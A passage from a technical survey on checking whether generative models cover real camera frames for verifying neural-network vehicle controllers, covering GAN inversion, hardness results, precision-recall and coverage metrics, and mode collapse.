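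A generator with one latent number z between −1 and 1 and two pixels shows how this works. The first pixel is max(z, 0), the second is max(−z, 0), and the real frame has the value 0.5 in both. Over the whole interval, each pixel can take any value from 0 to 1, so the lower bound on the distance is 0. Splitting the interval at z = 0 raises this bound to 0.5, because the second pixel is always 0 in the upper half and the first is always 0 in the lower half. The latent value z = 0.5 gives the image (0.5, 0), which is exactly 0.5 from the frame, so the search is complete. Gradient descent could have found the same latent value, but it couldn't have shown that no other image is closer.

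Katz and colleagues used this kind of search in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*. For the steering bounds, they combined branch and bound with a verification algorithm called DeepZ and stopped within 0.0001 of the true optimum. They point out that finding the nearest generated image also means minimising a convex function of a network's output over a region of inputs, so a verifier that optimises can solve it too.

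### Hardness results for ReLU generators

No known method is both fast and guaranteed to find the closest image for every generator, and theoretical results give reason to expect that none exists. These results concern ReLU networks, in which each neuron replaces negative values with zero. The range of such a network is made up of flat pieces. Finding the nearest image within one piece is an easy convex problem, but the number of pieces makes it hard to search the whole range.

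Lei and colleagues proved that deciding whether a four-layer ReLU network can produce a given output exactly is NP-complete. They did this by converting a logic puzzle into a generator. The puzzle has n true-or-false variables and a list of clauses, each requiring at least one of three conditions to hold. Each latent number represents a variable, with 1 for true and −1 for false, and the first two layers limit these numbers to the range from −1 to 1. For each clause, a neuron outputs 1 if all three conditions fail and 0 if at least one holds. The network's first output is the sum of these neurons' outputs, and its second is the sum of the absolute values of the limited latent numbers. The second output equals n only if every limited number is 1 or −1, and in that case the first is 0 only if every clause holds. The network can therefore produce (0, n) exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

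In *On the Fine-Grained Hardness of Inverting Generative Models*, Duman Keles and Hegde (2023) estimated how the time must grow with the length n of the latent vector, assuming widely used conjectures that such puzzles take exponential time. Under the stronger conjecture, no algorithm can decide exact membership for every generator in substantially fewer than 2ⁿ steps. The same limit applies to deciding whether some generated image lies within a given distance, if that distance is the sum of the absolute pixel differences. For Euclidean distance, they obtain a somewhat weaker exponential limit from the weaker conjecture. They prove this limit for latent vectors of zeros and ones, and state without proof that it extends to real numbers. Approximate answers can also be hard to find. *MixCon* (2020) proves that for two-layer ReLU networks, no polynomial-time algorithm can always achieve a certain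 constant accuracy, unless every problem in NP has a fast randomised algorithm.

The number of images needed for a simple grid search can grow quickly with the number of latent dimensions. Suppose that moving the latent vector moves the image by at most ten times the same distance, and that each latent number runs from −0.8 to 0.8. If every latent vector in the box lies within 0.005 of a grid point, the smallest distance found on the grid exceeds the true projection distance by at most 0.05, so subtracting 0.05 gives a certified lower bound. This takes about 51,000 images for two latent numbers, 10¹⁰ for four and 10²⁷ for ten. Branch and bound usually needs far less computation because it discards large regions early, but the theorems suggest that no refinement will avoid exponential growth for every generator.

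These are worst-case results about networks built to encode puzzles, and a trained generator may be much easier to invert. Lei and colleagues also proved that exact inversion takes only polynomial time, with high probability, if the weights are random and each layer is at least 2.1 times as wide as the one before. *When and How Can Deep Generative Models be Inverted?* (2020) derives conditions for recovery from the fact that ReLU layers set many of their values to zero. But both guarantees of exact recovery assume that the generator produced the image, which is unknown for a real frame. The taxi generator also doesn't meet the width condition, because its four hidden layers have 256 neurons each and its output has 128 pixels. A certified search is still realistic for this generator because its latent vector is short.

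### Testing the search on generated images

If we cannot obtain a lower bound, we can still test the search on images the generator is known to produce. We draw a latent vector z* from the box, generate G(s, z*), and run the search on that image without using z*. The true projection distance is zero, so any substantial error in the result comes from the search.

*Exploiting GAN Internal Capacity for High-Quality Reconstruction of Natural Images* (Pividori, Grinblat and Uzal, 2019) applies this search to BigGAN, a generator trained on a large collection of everyday photographs. In preliminary trials with generated images as targets, the search often got stuck when it minimised only the pixel error. After Pividori and colleagues added a second error term based on an image classifier's internal features, the search reproduced 1,000 generated images almost perfectly. They then ran it on 1,000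 real photographs. The images it found had related content but differed substantially from the originals, and they concluded that the generator cannot produce those photographs from its latent space.

The same conclusion would have had little support without the test on generated images. In a digit experiment by Lei and colleagues, the targets were generated digits with added noise, so a close match existed, but gradient descent almost always failed to find the best latent vector. Someone who saw only the errors might have attributed them to the generator rather than the search.

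Asperti and Tonelli compared how well StyleGAN could reconstruct generated faces and real faces selected for extreme combinations of features such as lighting, pose and hair colour. Their encoder had an average squared error of 0.026 on the generated faces and 0.251 on the real ones. A separate gradient search reconstructed the generated faces almost perfectly but clearly failed on the real ones. The 0.251 error is hard to interpret because it is larger than the average of 0.183 between two different faces from the selected set, even though the reconstructions kept the pose, background and lighting of their targets. The two figures may use different brightness scales.

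Success on generated images is good evidence that the search works, but real frames can be harder because they contain noise and objects that the generator has never produced. These can create local minima that don't exist for a clean generated image. A stricter test adds a known disturbance r, such as simulated sensor noise or a shadow, and searches for the nearest image to G(s, z*) + r. The projection distance is at most ‖r‖, because z* achieves that value, so any larger result proves that the search failed. The test should include latent vectors near the corners of the box, which random draws seldom reach when there are many latent numbers.

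### Searching a larger set than the verified one

The upper bound holds only if the latent vector comes from the box the verifier used. Many inversion methods get their low errors by searching a larger set.

StyleGAN's latent vector has 512 numbers and comes from a space called Z. A small eight-layer network converts it into another 512-number vector in a space called W. Normally, the same W vector controls all 18 layers of the image-producing network. For inversion, researchers often let each layer have a different vector, so the search can adjust 9,216 numbers instead of 512. This larger space is called W+, and doing the same with Z vectors gives Z+. Other methods skip the early layers and search directly for the values those layers would have passed on, known as a feature map.

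*Revisiting Latent Space of GAN Inversion for Real Image Editing* (Katsumata, Vo and colleagues, 2023) compared these latent spaces on 50 face photographs, using one StyleGAN2 generator.

| What the search can change | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| One Z vector | 0.181 |
| A Z vector for each layer (Z+) | 0.121 |
| A W vector for each layer (W+) | 0.049 |
| A feature map and one Z vector | 0.027 |
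| A feature map and a Z vector for each later layer | 0.017 |

The error fell by a factor of ten across the table, although every row used the same generator weights. Part of the drop may come from easier searches, since the nearest image in Z is hard to find. But every other space in the table also contains images that no single Z vector can produce. When Katsumata and colleagues restricted W+ to a region typical of ordinary W vectors, the error rose from 0.049 to 0.120. This suggests that much of the advantage of W+ comes from combinations that the generator doesn't normally use.

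Pividori and colleagues found a similar gap within BigGAN. The generator's first layer multiplies the latent vector by a matrix, so the layer's possible outputs form a flat subspace of a space with typically ten to a hundred times as many dimensions. When the search could use the whole space, the real photographs it had failed to match had low errors, similar to those of generated images. The researchers present this as unused capacity in the generator that is useful for editing. For a proof, though, the low errors apply to a different set of images from those BigGAN can produce from a latent vector. Pividori and colleagues also point out that each later layer can represent at least as many images as the one before. At the output layer, every possible image, including random noise, has an error of zero.

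Searching an enlarged space can hide the failures that a coverage measurement is meant to detect. Kang and colleagues took a generator trained on aligned faces and inverted photographs that they had shifted, rotated or rescaled. They report the peak signal-to-noise ratio, where an increase of 10 decibels means a tenth of the squared error. When they shifted the photographs by 150 pixels, the ratio fell from 21.8 to 18.5 decibels for a restricted search in W+, but only from 26.5 to 26.4 for a search that included a 16-by-16 feature map. If a vehicle's camera were knocked out of alignment, the second kind of search would indicate that the generator covers the new frames, even though the verified range might contain nothing like them.

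One could instead verify the enlarged set. In the taxi generator, this would mean replacing the four inputs with 256 free variables at the first hidden layer. The verifier's bounds would become much looser. The link between image and state would also disappear, because the state enters the generator before that layer.

Even a search in the original latent space can leave the verified set unless it is restricted to the box. In 2016, Creswell and Bharath tested a generator of handwritten characters that had been trained with latent numbers from a fixed interval. Clipping the search to that interval raised the average absolute pixel error from 0.023 to 0.045. For handwritten digits, the error rose less, from 0.027 to 0.032. They saw the low errors without clipping as good news because the search then needs no knowledge of the training distribution. For the character generator, however, an unclipped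 search would have understated the error within the interval by about half.

### Small errors on unfamiliar images

Creswell and Bharath trained their generators on 30 of the 50 alphabets in the Omniglot collection and inverted characters from the other 20. Most reconstructions were sharp and kept details such as small circles, but one failed badly. The average absolute error was 0.020 with a normal latent distribution.

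A small error therefore doesn't show that an image resembles the training data as a whole. The generator had presumably learned to draw strokes, and could combine them into letters that weren't in its training data. This isn't a problem for the coverage premise, which requires only that a frame lie within ε of the range. If a generator trained on dry runways happens to match frames of a wet one, the proof applies to those frames too, provided the state and latent box are right. But engineers can't use a small projection distance as a sign that the training data included the conditions in the frame. A generator that can draw unfamiliar letters can probably also draw shapes that belong to no alphabet, and in a vehicle proof the controller would have to be safe on the equivalent extra images.

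An average over pixels can also make an error look smaller than it is. If ink covers about 78 pixels of a 28 by 28 character image, or a tenth of it, a completely blank image has an average absolute error of only 0.1. An error of 0.02 is equivalent to about 16 completely wrong pixels, or a fifth of the number covered by ink.

The Omniglot result also depended on the generator. In 2018, Creswell and Bharath repeated the experiment with standard designs, which only partly reconstructed the unseen characters. The mean squared error was 0.588 for an ordinary GAN, 0.305 for one trained with added noise, and 0.082 for a Wasserstein GAN, which uses a different training objective. The Wasserstein GAN's samples had looked varied, and only inversion revealed what it couldn't generate. A generator can therefore cover unfamiliar images well, but coverage has to be measured separately for each generator.

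### The taxi study's recall measurement

Katz and colleagues measured projection distance for the generator used in their proof. They define recall as the probability that a random training image lies in the generator's range. Because an exact match is unlikely, they computed the Euclidean distance from each of the 10,000 training images to the nearest generated image, with the state fixed at its recorded value. Recall at a given distance limit is then the share of training images within that limit. Plotting recall against the limit gives a cumulative curve that rises sooner for a better generator. To cover every training image, ε must be at least the distance at which the curve reaches 100%.

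Katz and colleagues compared two small generators with the same architecture. One learned to imitate the large original generator, with a small extra reward for images that the discriminator accepted. The other was trained adversarially, using only the original's discriminator. The imitation-trained generator had smaller, less scattered distances and a clearly better recall curve. They used it for the proof.

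The worst-matched images explain the difference. The imitation-trained generator's worst match showed the runway's edge line at a slightly wrong angle, in a state near the limit of the training range. The adversarially trained generator's worst match was missing large parts of a centre-line dash. That generator seemed to produce only views from between the dashes, a case of mode collapse. Detecting this known defect is good evidence that the measurement can rank generators.

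Katz and colleagues explain that a distance of 1 corresponds to changing a single pixel from white to black, though in most cases the error is spread over the whole image. If the same distance is spread evenly over 128 pixels, each pixel changes by about 0.09, or 23 of 256 grey levels. These changes are very different for a controller, but they count equally in the recall curve.

Katz and colleagues also used the measurement when choosing the latent box. The original generator was trained with latent numbers between −1 and 1, but they narrowed the limits to ±0.8 to avoid artefacts, which removed 36% of the square of latent vectors. A smaller box can never bring a frame closer to the range, so the cut could only lower recall or leave it unchanged. They report no significant loss but give no figures. Recall is a suitable check for this cut because it tests whether the discarded latent vectors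 were needed to match any recorded image.

However, the generators had learned from these same 10,000 images, directly or through the original generator, so the results don't show how close the range comes to new images, even from the same simulator. The training images were all simulated and covered only a 200-metre stretch of one runway. Preprocessing had also set the average brightness of every image to 0.5, which removed overall differences in exposure before the comparison. The study did not measure the distance from the range to any real frame. Its safety proof used ε = 0, so it doesn't cover any image whose distance from the range is above zero, however well the generator scores on recall.

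### Pixel distance and perceptual distance

All the definitions so far compare images pixel by pixel. Image-editing research often adds a perceptual distance, computed by passing both images through a network trained for another task, such as classifying photographs, and comparing the network's internal features. Katsumata et al. and Kang et al. both minimise a weighted sum of pixel error and perceptual distance. Adding the perceptual distance reduces blur, and the BigGAN trials suggest that it also gives the search better directions.

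Creswell and Bharath argue against using a classifier's features to evaluate a generator. The features may suit only images like those the classifier was trained on, and may leave out information that its task doesn't require. A network that distinguishes cars from trucks, for example, can ignore their colour. Two images may then have nearly the same features even though the controller responds to them differently.

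The tolerance for small shifts that makes perceptual distance attractive can be a fault when the images guide a vehicle. Suppose an image 8 pixels high and 16 pixels wide shows a vertical line that is one pixel wide and 0.5 brighter than the background. Moving the line sideways by one pixel changes 16 pixels by 0.5 each, a Euclidean distance of 2. Brightening the whole image by 0.1 gives a distance of only about 1.1. A person may regard the shift as the smaller change, but a controller that estimates its position from the line may steer differently because of it.

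A search can still use perceptual distance, computed from a classifier's features, to escape local minima. It can minimise perceptual distance first, then pixel distance, and report only the final image's pixel distance. That distance is an upper bound on the smallest pixel distance the generator can achieve, however the search found the latent vector.

By contrast, the tolerance in the proof should be a pixel distance. If ε limited a perceptual distance, the verifier would have to consider every image whose features lie within ε of a generated image's features. Every pixel would become a free input, and the feature network would become part of the input condition. The set might also include images with large pixel differences that don't affect the features. A limit on the difference at each pixel is much simpler, because the verifier can represent it as a box.

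The Euclidean distance in the taxi study is poorly suited to a verifier that accepts only intervals. To cover all images within a Euclidean distance ε, the verifier would need a box that allows every pixel to change by ε. With 128 pixels, the corners of that box are √128 ≈ 11.3 times ε away, so the controller would have to be safe on many images farther away than ε. It is better to search directly for the latent vector with the smallest maximum pixel difference. The only change to branch and bound is to use the largest gap between the frame and the pixel intervals as the lower bound.

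## Precision and recall scores for generative models

Searching for the nearest generated image can take minutes per frame, and a large error may only mean that the search failed. People who train generators usually run a quicker check. They compute a score that compares thousands of generated images with an equal number from a reference set. The literature calls the reference images "real", though for the taxi generator they would be simulated frames. Some of these scores are meant to measure how much of the reference data the generator covers. If they measured coverage in the sense of the coverage premise, a high score could replace the search.

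### Why the Fréchet distance cannot separate two faults

The most common score is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or Fréchet distance for short. The image classifier Inception converts each image into a list of numbers, its features. The score then compares the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of the features in the two sets, where r stands for real and g for generated:

‖μr − μg‖² + Tr(Σr + Σg − 2(ΣrΣg)^½).

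Lower values are better. *Toward a Generalization Metric for Deep Generative Models* (Thanh-Tung and Tran, 2020) points out that even a value of zero doesn't guarantee the two distributions are the same, because the formula uses only means and covariances.

With a single feature, the formula reduces to (μr − μg)² + (σr − σg)², where σ is the standard deviation. Suppose the real images have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A generator whose images have mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5 produces too few unusual images. One whose images have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5 produces many images unlike any real one. Both generators score 0.25, although only the first fault can leave real images out of a safety proof.

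Fréchet distance can fail to show that a trained generator lacks variety. In *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019) compared four versions of the face generator StyleGAN. Two had almost the same Fréchet distance, although one produced good faces with limited variety and the other produced nearly all poor faces. BigGAN scored quite well on lemons and broccoli even though it missed much of their variety. Images in these classes differ little from one another, so missing some of them barely changes the mean and covariance used to compute the distance.

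### Precision and recall as a curve

Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues proposed two separate numbers in *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (2018). Precision is the share of generated images that resemble real data, and recall is the share of real data that resembles generated images. Sykes, Simon and Rabin (2024), in *Unifying and extending Precision Recall metrics for assessing generative models*, restate the formal definition. Let P be the distribution of real images and Q that of generated ones. A precision α and a recall β are attainable together if some distribution μ satisfies

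P ≥ βμ and Q ≥ αμ.

μ describes a common part that makes up at least a fraction β of the real data and at least a fraction α of the generated data. The best attainable pairs (α, β) form a curve.

Suppose 95% of real frames show day and 5% show night, while a generator produces equal numbers of each. Setting μ equal to P gives a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.53. Setting it equal to Q gives a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1. The curve between these pairs shows that the generator has the wrong proportions. A generator that produces only day images has a recall of at most 0.95. For a proof of coverage, the relevant value is the highest recall on the curve, because it is the share of real data that the generator can produce at all, however rarely.

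To estimate the precision-recall curve, Sajjadi and colleagues clustered the features of real and generated images and compared the number of each in every cluster. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found that this method rated three of their four StyleGAN versions as essentially perfect, including the one that produced poor faces. It gave the lowest precision to a version that produced high-quality but very similar faces. They suspect that these faces filled clusters containing no real images.

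### The nearest-neighbour algorithm

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues estimate only the two ends of the curve. They run 50,000 real and 50,000 generated images through VGG-16, a classifier trained on everyday photographs, and use the 4,096 values in one of its last layers as each image's features. They then place a ball around each image's features that reaches to its kth nearest neighbour in the same set. Together, the balls around the real images approximate the region where real images lie, and those around the generated images approximate what the generator can produce.

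Write r₁ to r_N for the features of the real images, g₁ to g_M for those of the generated images, and B(x) for the ball around x. Then

precision = (number of gⱼ that lie in B(rᵢ) for at least one i) / M,

recall = (number of rᵢ that lie in B(gⱼ) for at least one j) / N.

A larger k enlarges the balls and raises both scores. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues chose k = 3 because it usually kept the scores away from 0 and 1 in their trials. The computation takes about eight minutes on one graphics processor.

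The scores were tested using truncation, which pulls StyleGAN's latent vectors towards their average. With full truncation, every generated face is practically the same, and precision was high while recall was zero. With less truncation, recall rose and precision fell, as expected, whereas both rose when measured with the cluster method.

They also compared seven ways to truncate. Limiting each number of the input latent vector separately, as a latent box does, gave a clearly worse trade-off between precision and recall than the methods that work in StyleGAN's intermediate latent space. In StyleGAN, at least, the most extreme input vectors do not reliably produce bad images, so a box discards good images along with bad ones. The taxi generator has only two latent numbers and may behave differently.

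### Density and the coverage score

Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, found several faults in these scores. When they drew both sets from the same 64-dimensional normal distribution, precision was 0.68 and recall 0.67, although a perfect match should give values near 1. Outliers also distorted the scores. An unusual generated image has distant neighbours and therefore a large ball, which can contain real images that are far from every generated image. Adding the most unusual StyleGAN images to a sample raised recall by more than 11% for faces and 15% for bedrooms.

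Naeem and colleagues therefore place balls only around the real images, which usually include fewer outliers. They define

density = (number of pairs i, j for which gⱼ lies in B(rᵢ)) / (k × M),

coverage score = (number of rᵢ for which B(rᵢ) contains at least one gⱼ) / N.

Density replaces precision, and coverage replaces recall. A generated image adds little to density if it lies only in one large ball around a real outlier, and more if it lies in many balls in a crowded region. Density can therefore exceed 1. *VideoMDM* (2026), on generating human motion, proposes a variant of recall with the same formula as coverage, because standard recall uses balls around generated samples and so gives higher scores for exaggerated variety.

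The coverage score also has a known expected value for a perfect generator. If all the other images, real and generated, are ranked by distance from one real image, and the two sets are equally large and come from the same distribution, each place in the ranking is equally likely to hold a real or a generated image. The ball contains no generated image only if the first k places all hold real ones, which happens with a probability of about 1/2ᵏ. The expected score is therefore about 1 − 1/2ᵏ, or 50% for k = 1 and 97% for k = 5. Naeem and colleagues recommend k = 5 and 10,000 images per set.

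### A worked example

Suppose each image is described by a single feature value. The reference set contains 95 day frames, evenly spaced from 0 to 1, and five night frames at 10, 10.1, 10.2, 10.3 and 10.4. The generator produces 99 images, evenly spaced from 0 to 1, and one image at 6 that resembles neither day nor night.

With k = 1, the stray's ball extends to its nearest generated neighbour, which is at 1. The ball has radius 5 and runs from 1 to 11, so it contains all five night frames. The stray is a single bad image, but it raises recall from 95% to 100%, although the nearest generated image is 4 away from the closest night frame.

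The coverage score handles this case correctly. Each night frame's ball has a radius of 0.1 and contains no generated image, while every day frame's ball contains at least one. The score is 95%. (The even spacing matters here, because with randomly placed images and k = 1 about half of the day frames would fail too.)

The result changes at the recommended k = 5. There are only five night frames, so the fifth-nearest neighbour of each is the day frame at 1. The ball around each night frame now has a radius of at least 9 and contains the stray.

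| Score | k = 1 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 99% | 100% |
| Recall | 100% | 100% |
| Coverage score | 95% | 100% |

With k = 5, the stray generated image also counts as realistic because it lies in the night frames' balls. All three scores are then perfect, even though the generator produces no night images. Whenever the reference set has k or fewer frames of a condition, the balls around those frames must extend beyond the condition, so the coverage score can be high even if the generator produces no images of that condition.

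### Two memorised images

Thanh-Tung and Tran constructed an extreme case for the nearest-neighbour scores, in which a generator produces only the two training images that are farthest apart. With k = 1, the ball around each image extends to the other. Both balls contain every training image, because no two training images are farther apart than these. New images from the same source almost certainly lie inside as well, so recall is 1. Precision is also 1, because both generated images are training images.

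This exact case requires a sample of only two generated images. If the generator repeated them thousands of times, each copy would have an identical neighbour at distance zero, the balls would shrink to points, and recall would collapse. But large balls also occur in ordinary training. Thanh-Tung and Tran trained a GAN on handwritten digits with a deliberately high learning rate. Its images were very poor, yet recall was 1. They conclude that the scores work for good generators that spread their images evenly, and fail for bad ones that produce many outliers.

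### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position: All Current Generative Fidelity and Diversity Metrics are Flawed*, collected failure cases from earlier papers and turned them into automatic checks on artificial data. Of 30 criteria, precision met 11, recall 9, density 18 and coverage 13. Some criteria concern tabular data and matter little for images, but one relevant check compares two sets that differ greatly in one dimension and are identical in many others. None of the twelve scores they tested detected this difference reliably, because the identical dimensions dominate the distance. The same problem could arise with a camera image in which only the centre line has moved. Räisä and colleagues advise against using any of these scores to decide whether a generator is good in absolute terms.

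Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2025) tried to design scores with meaningful absolute values in *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage*. Their Clipped Coverage counts the generated images in each real image's ball, divides by k and caps the result at 1. They then rescale the average so that replacing a tenth of a perfect sample with noise lowers the score by a tenth. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, the best generators scored only about 0.4.

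In *GICDM*, Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2026) traced many of the remaining failures to hubs, points that are among the nearest neighbours of very many others. Two random vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, so the squared distance between them is roughly the sum of their squared distances from the centre. A point slightly closer to the centre than the rest is therefore closer to nearly every other point. A generated hub falls into many real balls and inflates the score. In one test, the real and generated points lay on separate spheres, so every score should have been zero, but in high dimensions all the standard scores were positive.

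Salvy and colleagues rescale the distances to remove hubs. In the benchmark by Räisä and colleagues, this raised the number of criteria that Clipped Coverage met from 18 to 22. The rescaling also reversed a result on an image generator with a setting that favours typical images and should therefore reduce variety. Turning on this setting raised Clipped Coverage from 0.64 to 0.83 without rescaling, but lowered it from 0.79 to 0.55 with it.

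*CADMA* (2026) addresses a different weakness, that a single generated image can make many real ones count as covered. It pairs each real image with at most one generated image in its ball and reports the share of real images that are paired. It also limits each ball's radius to the average radius. In the worked example with k = 5, this limit would be about 0.5, and the score would be 95%, which is correct. Across four tests with known target values, the average error was 0.21 for both recall and the coverage score, 0.035 for Clipped Coverage, and 0.027 for CADMA's score.

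However, some of these targets don't suit a safety proof. In two of the four tests, the generator produces fewer and fewer images from most classes and more from one. The target falls steadily, although the generator can still produce every class until the last step. Recall stays high, which counts as a large error against the target. But a high value is right for the coverage premise, which doesn't require the generator to match the camera's probabilities.

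Recall also varies between samples from the same trained generator. *The FID Lottery* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 0.0044 around an average recall of 0.314, about twice what counting error alone would produce. The coverage score had a standard deviation of 0.0016 around an average of 0.224. Recall varies more than coverage because its balls move with every new sample of generated images. A difference of 0.01 in recall between two generators could easily be due to chance.

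Published precision and recall scores are hard to compare because researchers compute them with different settings. *ROMS-IMLE* (2026) uses Inception features and k = 3, and interprets high recall as good coverage of the real data. *Not All Prediction Targets Keep Training-Free Diffusion Guidance on the Manifold* (2026) uses k = 5 and features from DINOv2, a newer image network, and checks only the ball around the nearest image.

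### From a high score to a valid proof

A generator can have perfect precision and recall scores and still make a proof worthless. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues describe their recall test as a way to tell whether the generator could reproduce a given image. If that description were literally true, a recall of 100% would support the coverage premise.

Suppose the taxi generator mirrors the state it is given. When asked for the view from three metres left of the centre line, it returns the view from three metres right, with the heading mirrored too. If the reference set contains each state and its mirrored counterpart equally often, the generated set as a whole still matches it perfectly. The scores don't change, because none of them uses the state. Now suppose the controller has a sign error and steers left when it should steer right. On the generated images the two errors cancel, so the verifier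 can prove that the aircraft stays on the runway. With a physical camera, the same controller steers away from the centre line.

Computing the scores separately for each state would prevent this, but it takes a lot of data. The taxi study divided its states into 16,384 cells, so 50,000 frames would leave about three per cell. The coverage score with k = 5 needs at least six frames in a cell to define the balls. Recall is easier to compute per cell because its balls surround generated images, which take almost no effort to produce.

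The scores also depend on how often the generator produces each image, whereas a proof covers the whole latent box. Recall can therefore be low because a random sample contains no night images, even if some vectors in the box produce them. Recall can also overstate what the proof covers, which is worse for safety. In the braking study, random draws almost never fall inside the verified box, so a high recall from ordinary samples would describe images that the proof doesn't cover. Anyone who computes these scores for a proof should draw the latent vectors from the box.

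Even then, a covered frame may be far from every generated image. The coverage premise uses one tolerance ε for all frames, but the radius of a ball depends on how crowded its neighbourhood is. In the worked example with k = 1, a night frame counts as covered although it is 4 away from the nearest generated image. A frame at −0.05 would not count, although it is only 0.05 away. No single ε gives both results, so a verifier has no tolerance to use.

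The distances are also between features, and as with the perceptual distances used in image editing, no one has proved how large a distance the controller can tolerate. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues also tried features that record more of an image's spatial layout, but these worked considerably worse than the ones they chose, presumably because they put more weight on exact positions. Features from a photograph classifier may also be poorly suited to small grey images. For generated handwritten digits that looked good, Naeem and colleagues obtained a density of 0.047 with such features and 0.491 with features from an untrained network.

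Each score is an average over frames, so it can be high even if the model fails on a rare condition. With a recall of 99%, a one-minute run at one frame per second would still contain an average of 0.6 frames counted as missed.

The recall that Katz and colleagues measured in the taxi study avoids most of these problems because it keeps the state fixed and uses pixel distances, but it is still an average over a finite set of frames.

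Low recall doesn't disprove coverage either. Recall was 0.67 for two identical distributions, and a frame can lie well within ε of the range but outside every ball.

### Where the scores help

The scores are most useful for choosing between generators before days of verification. If two generators have the same architecture and the settings are identical, a large drop in recall or coverage from one to the other is a good reason to look for mode collapse. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues used precision and recall to compare snapshots from a single training run, which differed widely in how they traded image quality for variety. Selecting by Fréchet distance alone would have favoured the snapshots with high recall.

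Precision and density can also indicate how many surplus images a verifier must handle. Computing them for several sizes of latent box would show roughly how much variety and how many artefacts each reduction in size removes. It is best to confirm the choice of box size with projection distances, because the balls used to compute the scores shrink or grow with the sample.

The individual decisions behind a score are often more informative than the score itself. *CADMA* sorts the images of a CIFAR-10 generator into groups and shows examples from each. The real images with no generated neighbour included old-style aircraft and roosters, and the generator produced too many red cars. Applied to a vehicle's camera frames, the same procedure would list the frames that the generator may be unable to match, and a search for the nearest generated image could start with those.

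## Mode collapse and missing rare conditions

A generator may fail to produce images of a wet runway for any of three reasons. The training data may contain no wet runways because the runway was always dry during recording. The data may include wet runways, but the generator may have dropped them during training, which is mode collapse. Or the designer may have excluded them by deleting those frames, narrowing the latent box, or giving the generator no input that could separate wet from dry.

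The remedy for a missing condition depends on why it is missing. If the camera never recorded it, only new recordings can supply it. If the generator dropped it, engineers can change the training, and if the design excludes it, they have to change the design.

Searching for the generated image nearest to a real one can help identify why a condition is missing. If the search can't match a wet frame from the training set, the condition was lost after the camera recorded it. Engineers can then repeat the search over the whole latent space. If they find a close match outside the latent box, the box excludes the image. If there is no close match anywhere, the generator probably dropped the condition, provided that the search works and the generator has an input that could represent wetness.

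### How adversarial training permits omissions

In GAN training, only the discriminator's feedback pushes the generator towards variety, and that feedback is weak for rare conditions. Suppose that training compares the discriminator's average score on training images with its average on generated ones, with scores from 0 to 1. One training image in 1,000 shows a wet runway, and the generator reproduces everything else perfectly. The discriminator separates the two sets best by scoring every wet image 1 and every other image 0. The averages then differ by only 0.001, so the generator receives almost no penalty for leaving out wet runways. GANs also train on small batches, and with 256 images per batch, 77% of batches contain no wet runway.

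Generators can also lose more common kinds of variety. *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* (Arora and Zhang, 2017) starts from the theoretical result that, with a discriminator of limited size n, the training objective can be within a margin γ of its best value even though the generator produces only about n log n/γ² different images.

A sampling argument proves that a generator with little variety can be nearly optimal, but not that training produces one. If a generator produces only m randomly chosen training images, any one discriminator's average score over those images differs from its average over all real images by roughly 1/√m. A discriminator with n adjustable parameters can behave in only a limited number of substantially different ways, so if m is large enough, the two averages nearly agree for all such discriminators at once. None of them can then distinguish the generator's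 output from real images, however varied the real images are.

### The birthday-paradox test

To find out whether it does, Arora and Zhang estimated how many different images trained GANs produce. Their test uses the fact that among 23 people, two probably share a birthday. A sample of s images contains s(s − 1)/2 pairs. If the generator produces N images with equal probability, each pair matches with probability 1/N, so

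P(at least one duplicate) ≈ 1 − exp(−s²/2N).

When half of all samples of size s contain a duplicate, N is about 0.72s², which Arora and Zhang round to s². Exact duplicates almost never occur because the latent numbers vary continuously. A program therefore picks the 20 most similar pairs in each sample, and a person decides whether any pair shows the same image.

A standard GAN was trained on more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities. When it generated samples of about 400 faces, at least half of the samples contained a duplicate, which suggests that it could produce at most 160,000 different faces, fewer than in the training data. Of the samples with 640 faces, 90% contained a duplicate, close to the 83% that the formula predicts. Another design, which trains an encoder together with the generator, needed samples of 1,000 faces before half of them contained a duplicate, so it produced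 up to a million different faces.

The variety of a single generator's output also differed between classes. For a GAN trained on CIFAR-10, Arora and Zhang report the sample size at which duplicates became more likely than not.

| Class | Sample size |
|---|---|
| Aeroplane, bird, deer, ship | 500 |
| Dog | 300 |
| Horse | 200 |
| Cat, truck | 100 |
| Car, frog | 50 |

A sample size of 50 corresponds to about 2,500 different cars, fewer than the 6,000 car photographs in the dataset. The duplicates were not copies of training images, so a check for memorised images would not have revealed the problem. In a simple further trial, the estimated number of different faces grew roughly in proportion to the size of the discriminator before levelling off, as the theory suggests.

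One frequent image can mislead the test. If a generator produces the same image 10% of the time and never repeats anything else, a sample of 20 has a 61% chance of containing a duplicate. Something similar happened with bedrooms, where 43 of 900 generated images had the same noise pattern. The test also measures only repetition, which is a more serious limitation for a safety proof. A generator that produces endless different views of a dry runway but never a wet one passes easily.

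For a conditional generator, the test should also keep the state fixed and draw latent vectors from the latent box. Duplicates are then a fault only if real camera frames from that state vary more than the generated images. The collapsed taxi generator, which produced only views from between the centre-line dashes, would probably fail this comparison.

### Finding the missing objects

A count of different images doesn't show what is missing. To find out, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, used a segmentation network to assign every pixel to one of 336 object classes. They then compared the average area that each class covered in 10,000 generated images and 10,000 training images.

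A Progressive GAN trained on church photographs produced images in which people, cars and fences covered much less area than in the training images. Another, trained on bedrooms, left out people, cushions, carpets and lamps. StyleGAN matched the bedroom photographs much better but still produced too few doors, wardrobes and people. Rarity alone doesn't explain the omissions, because the church generator underrepresented people more than fountains, which are less common in the training data.

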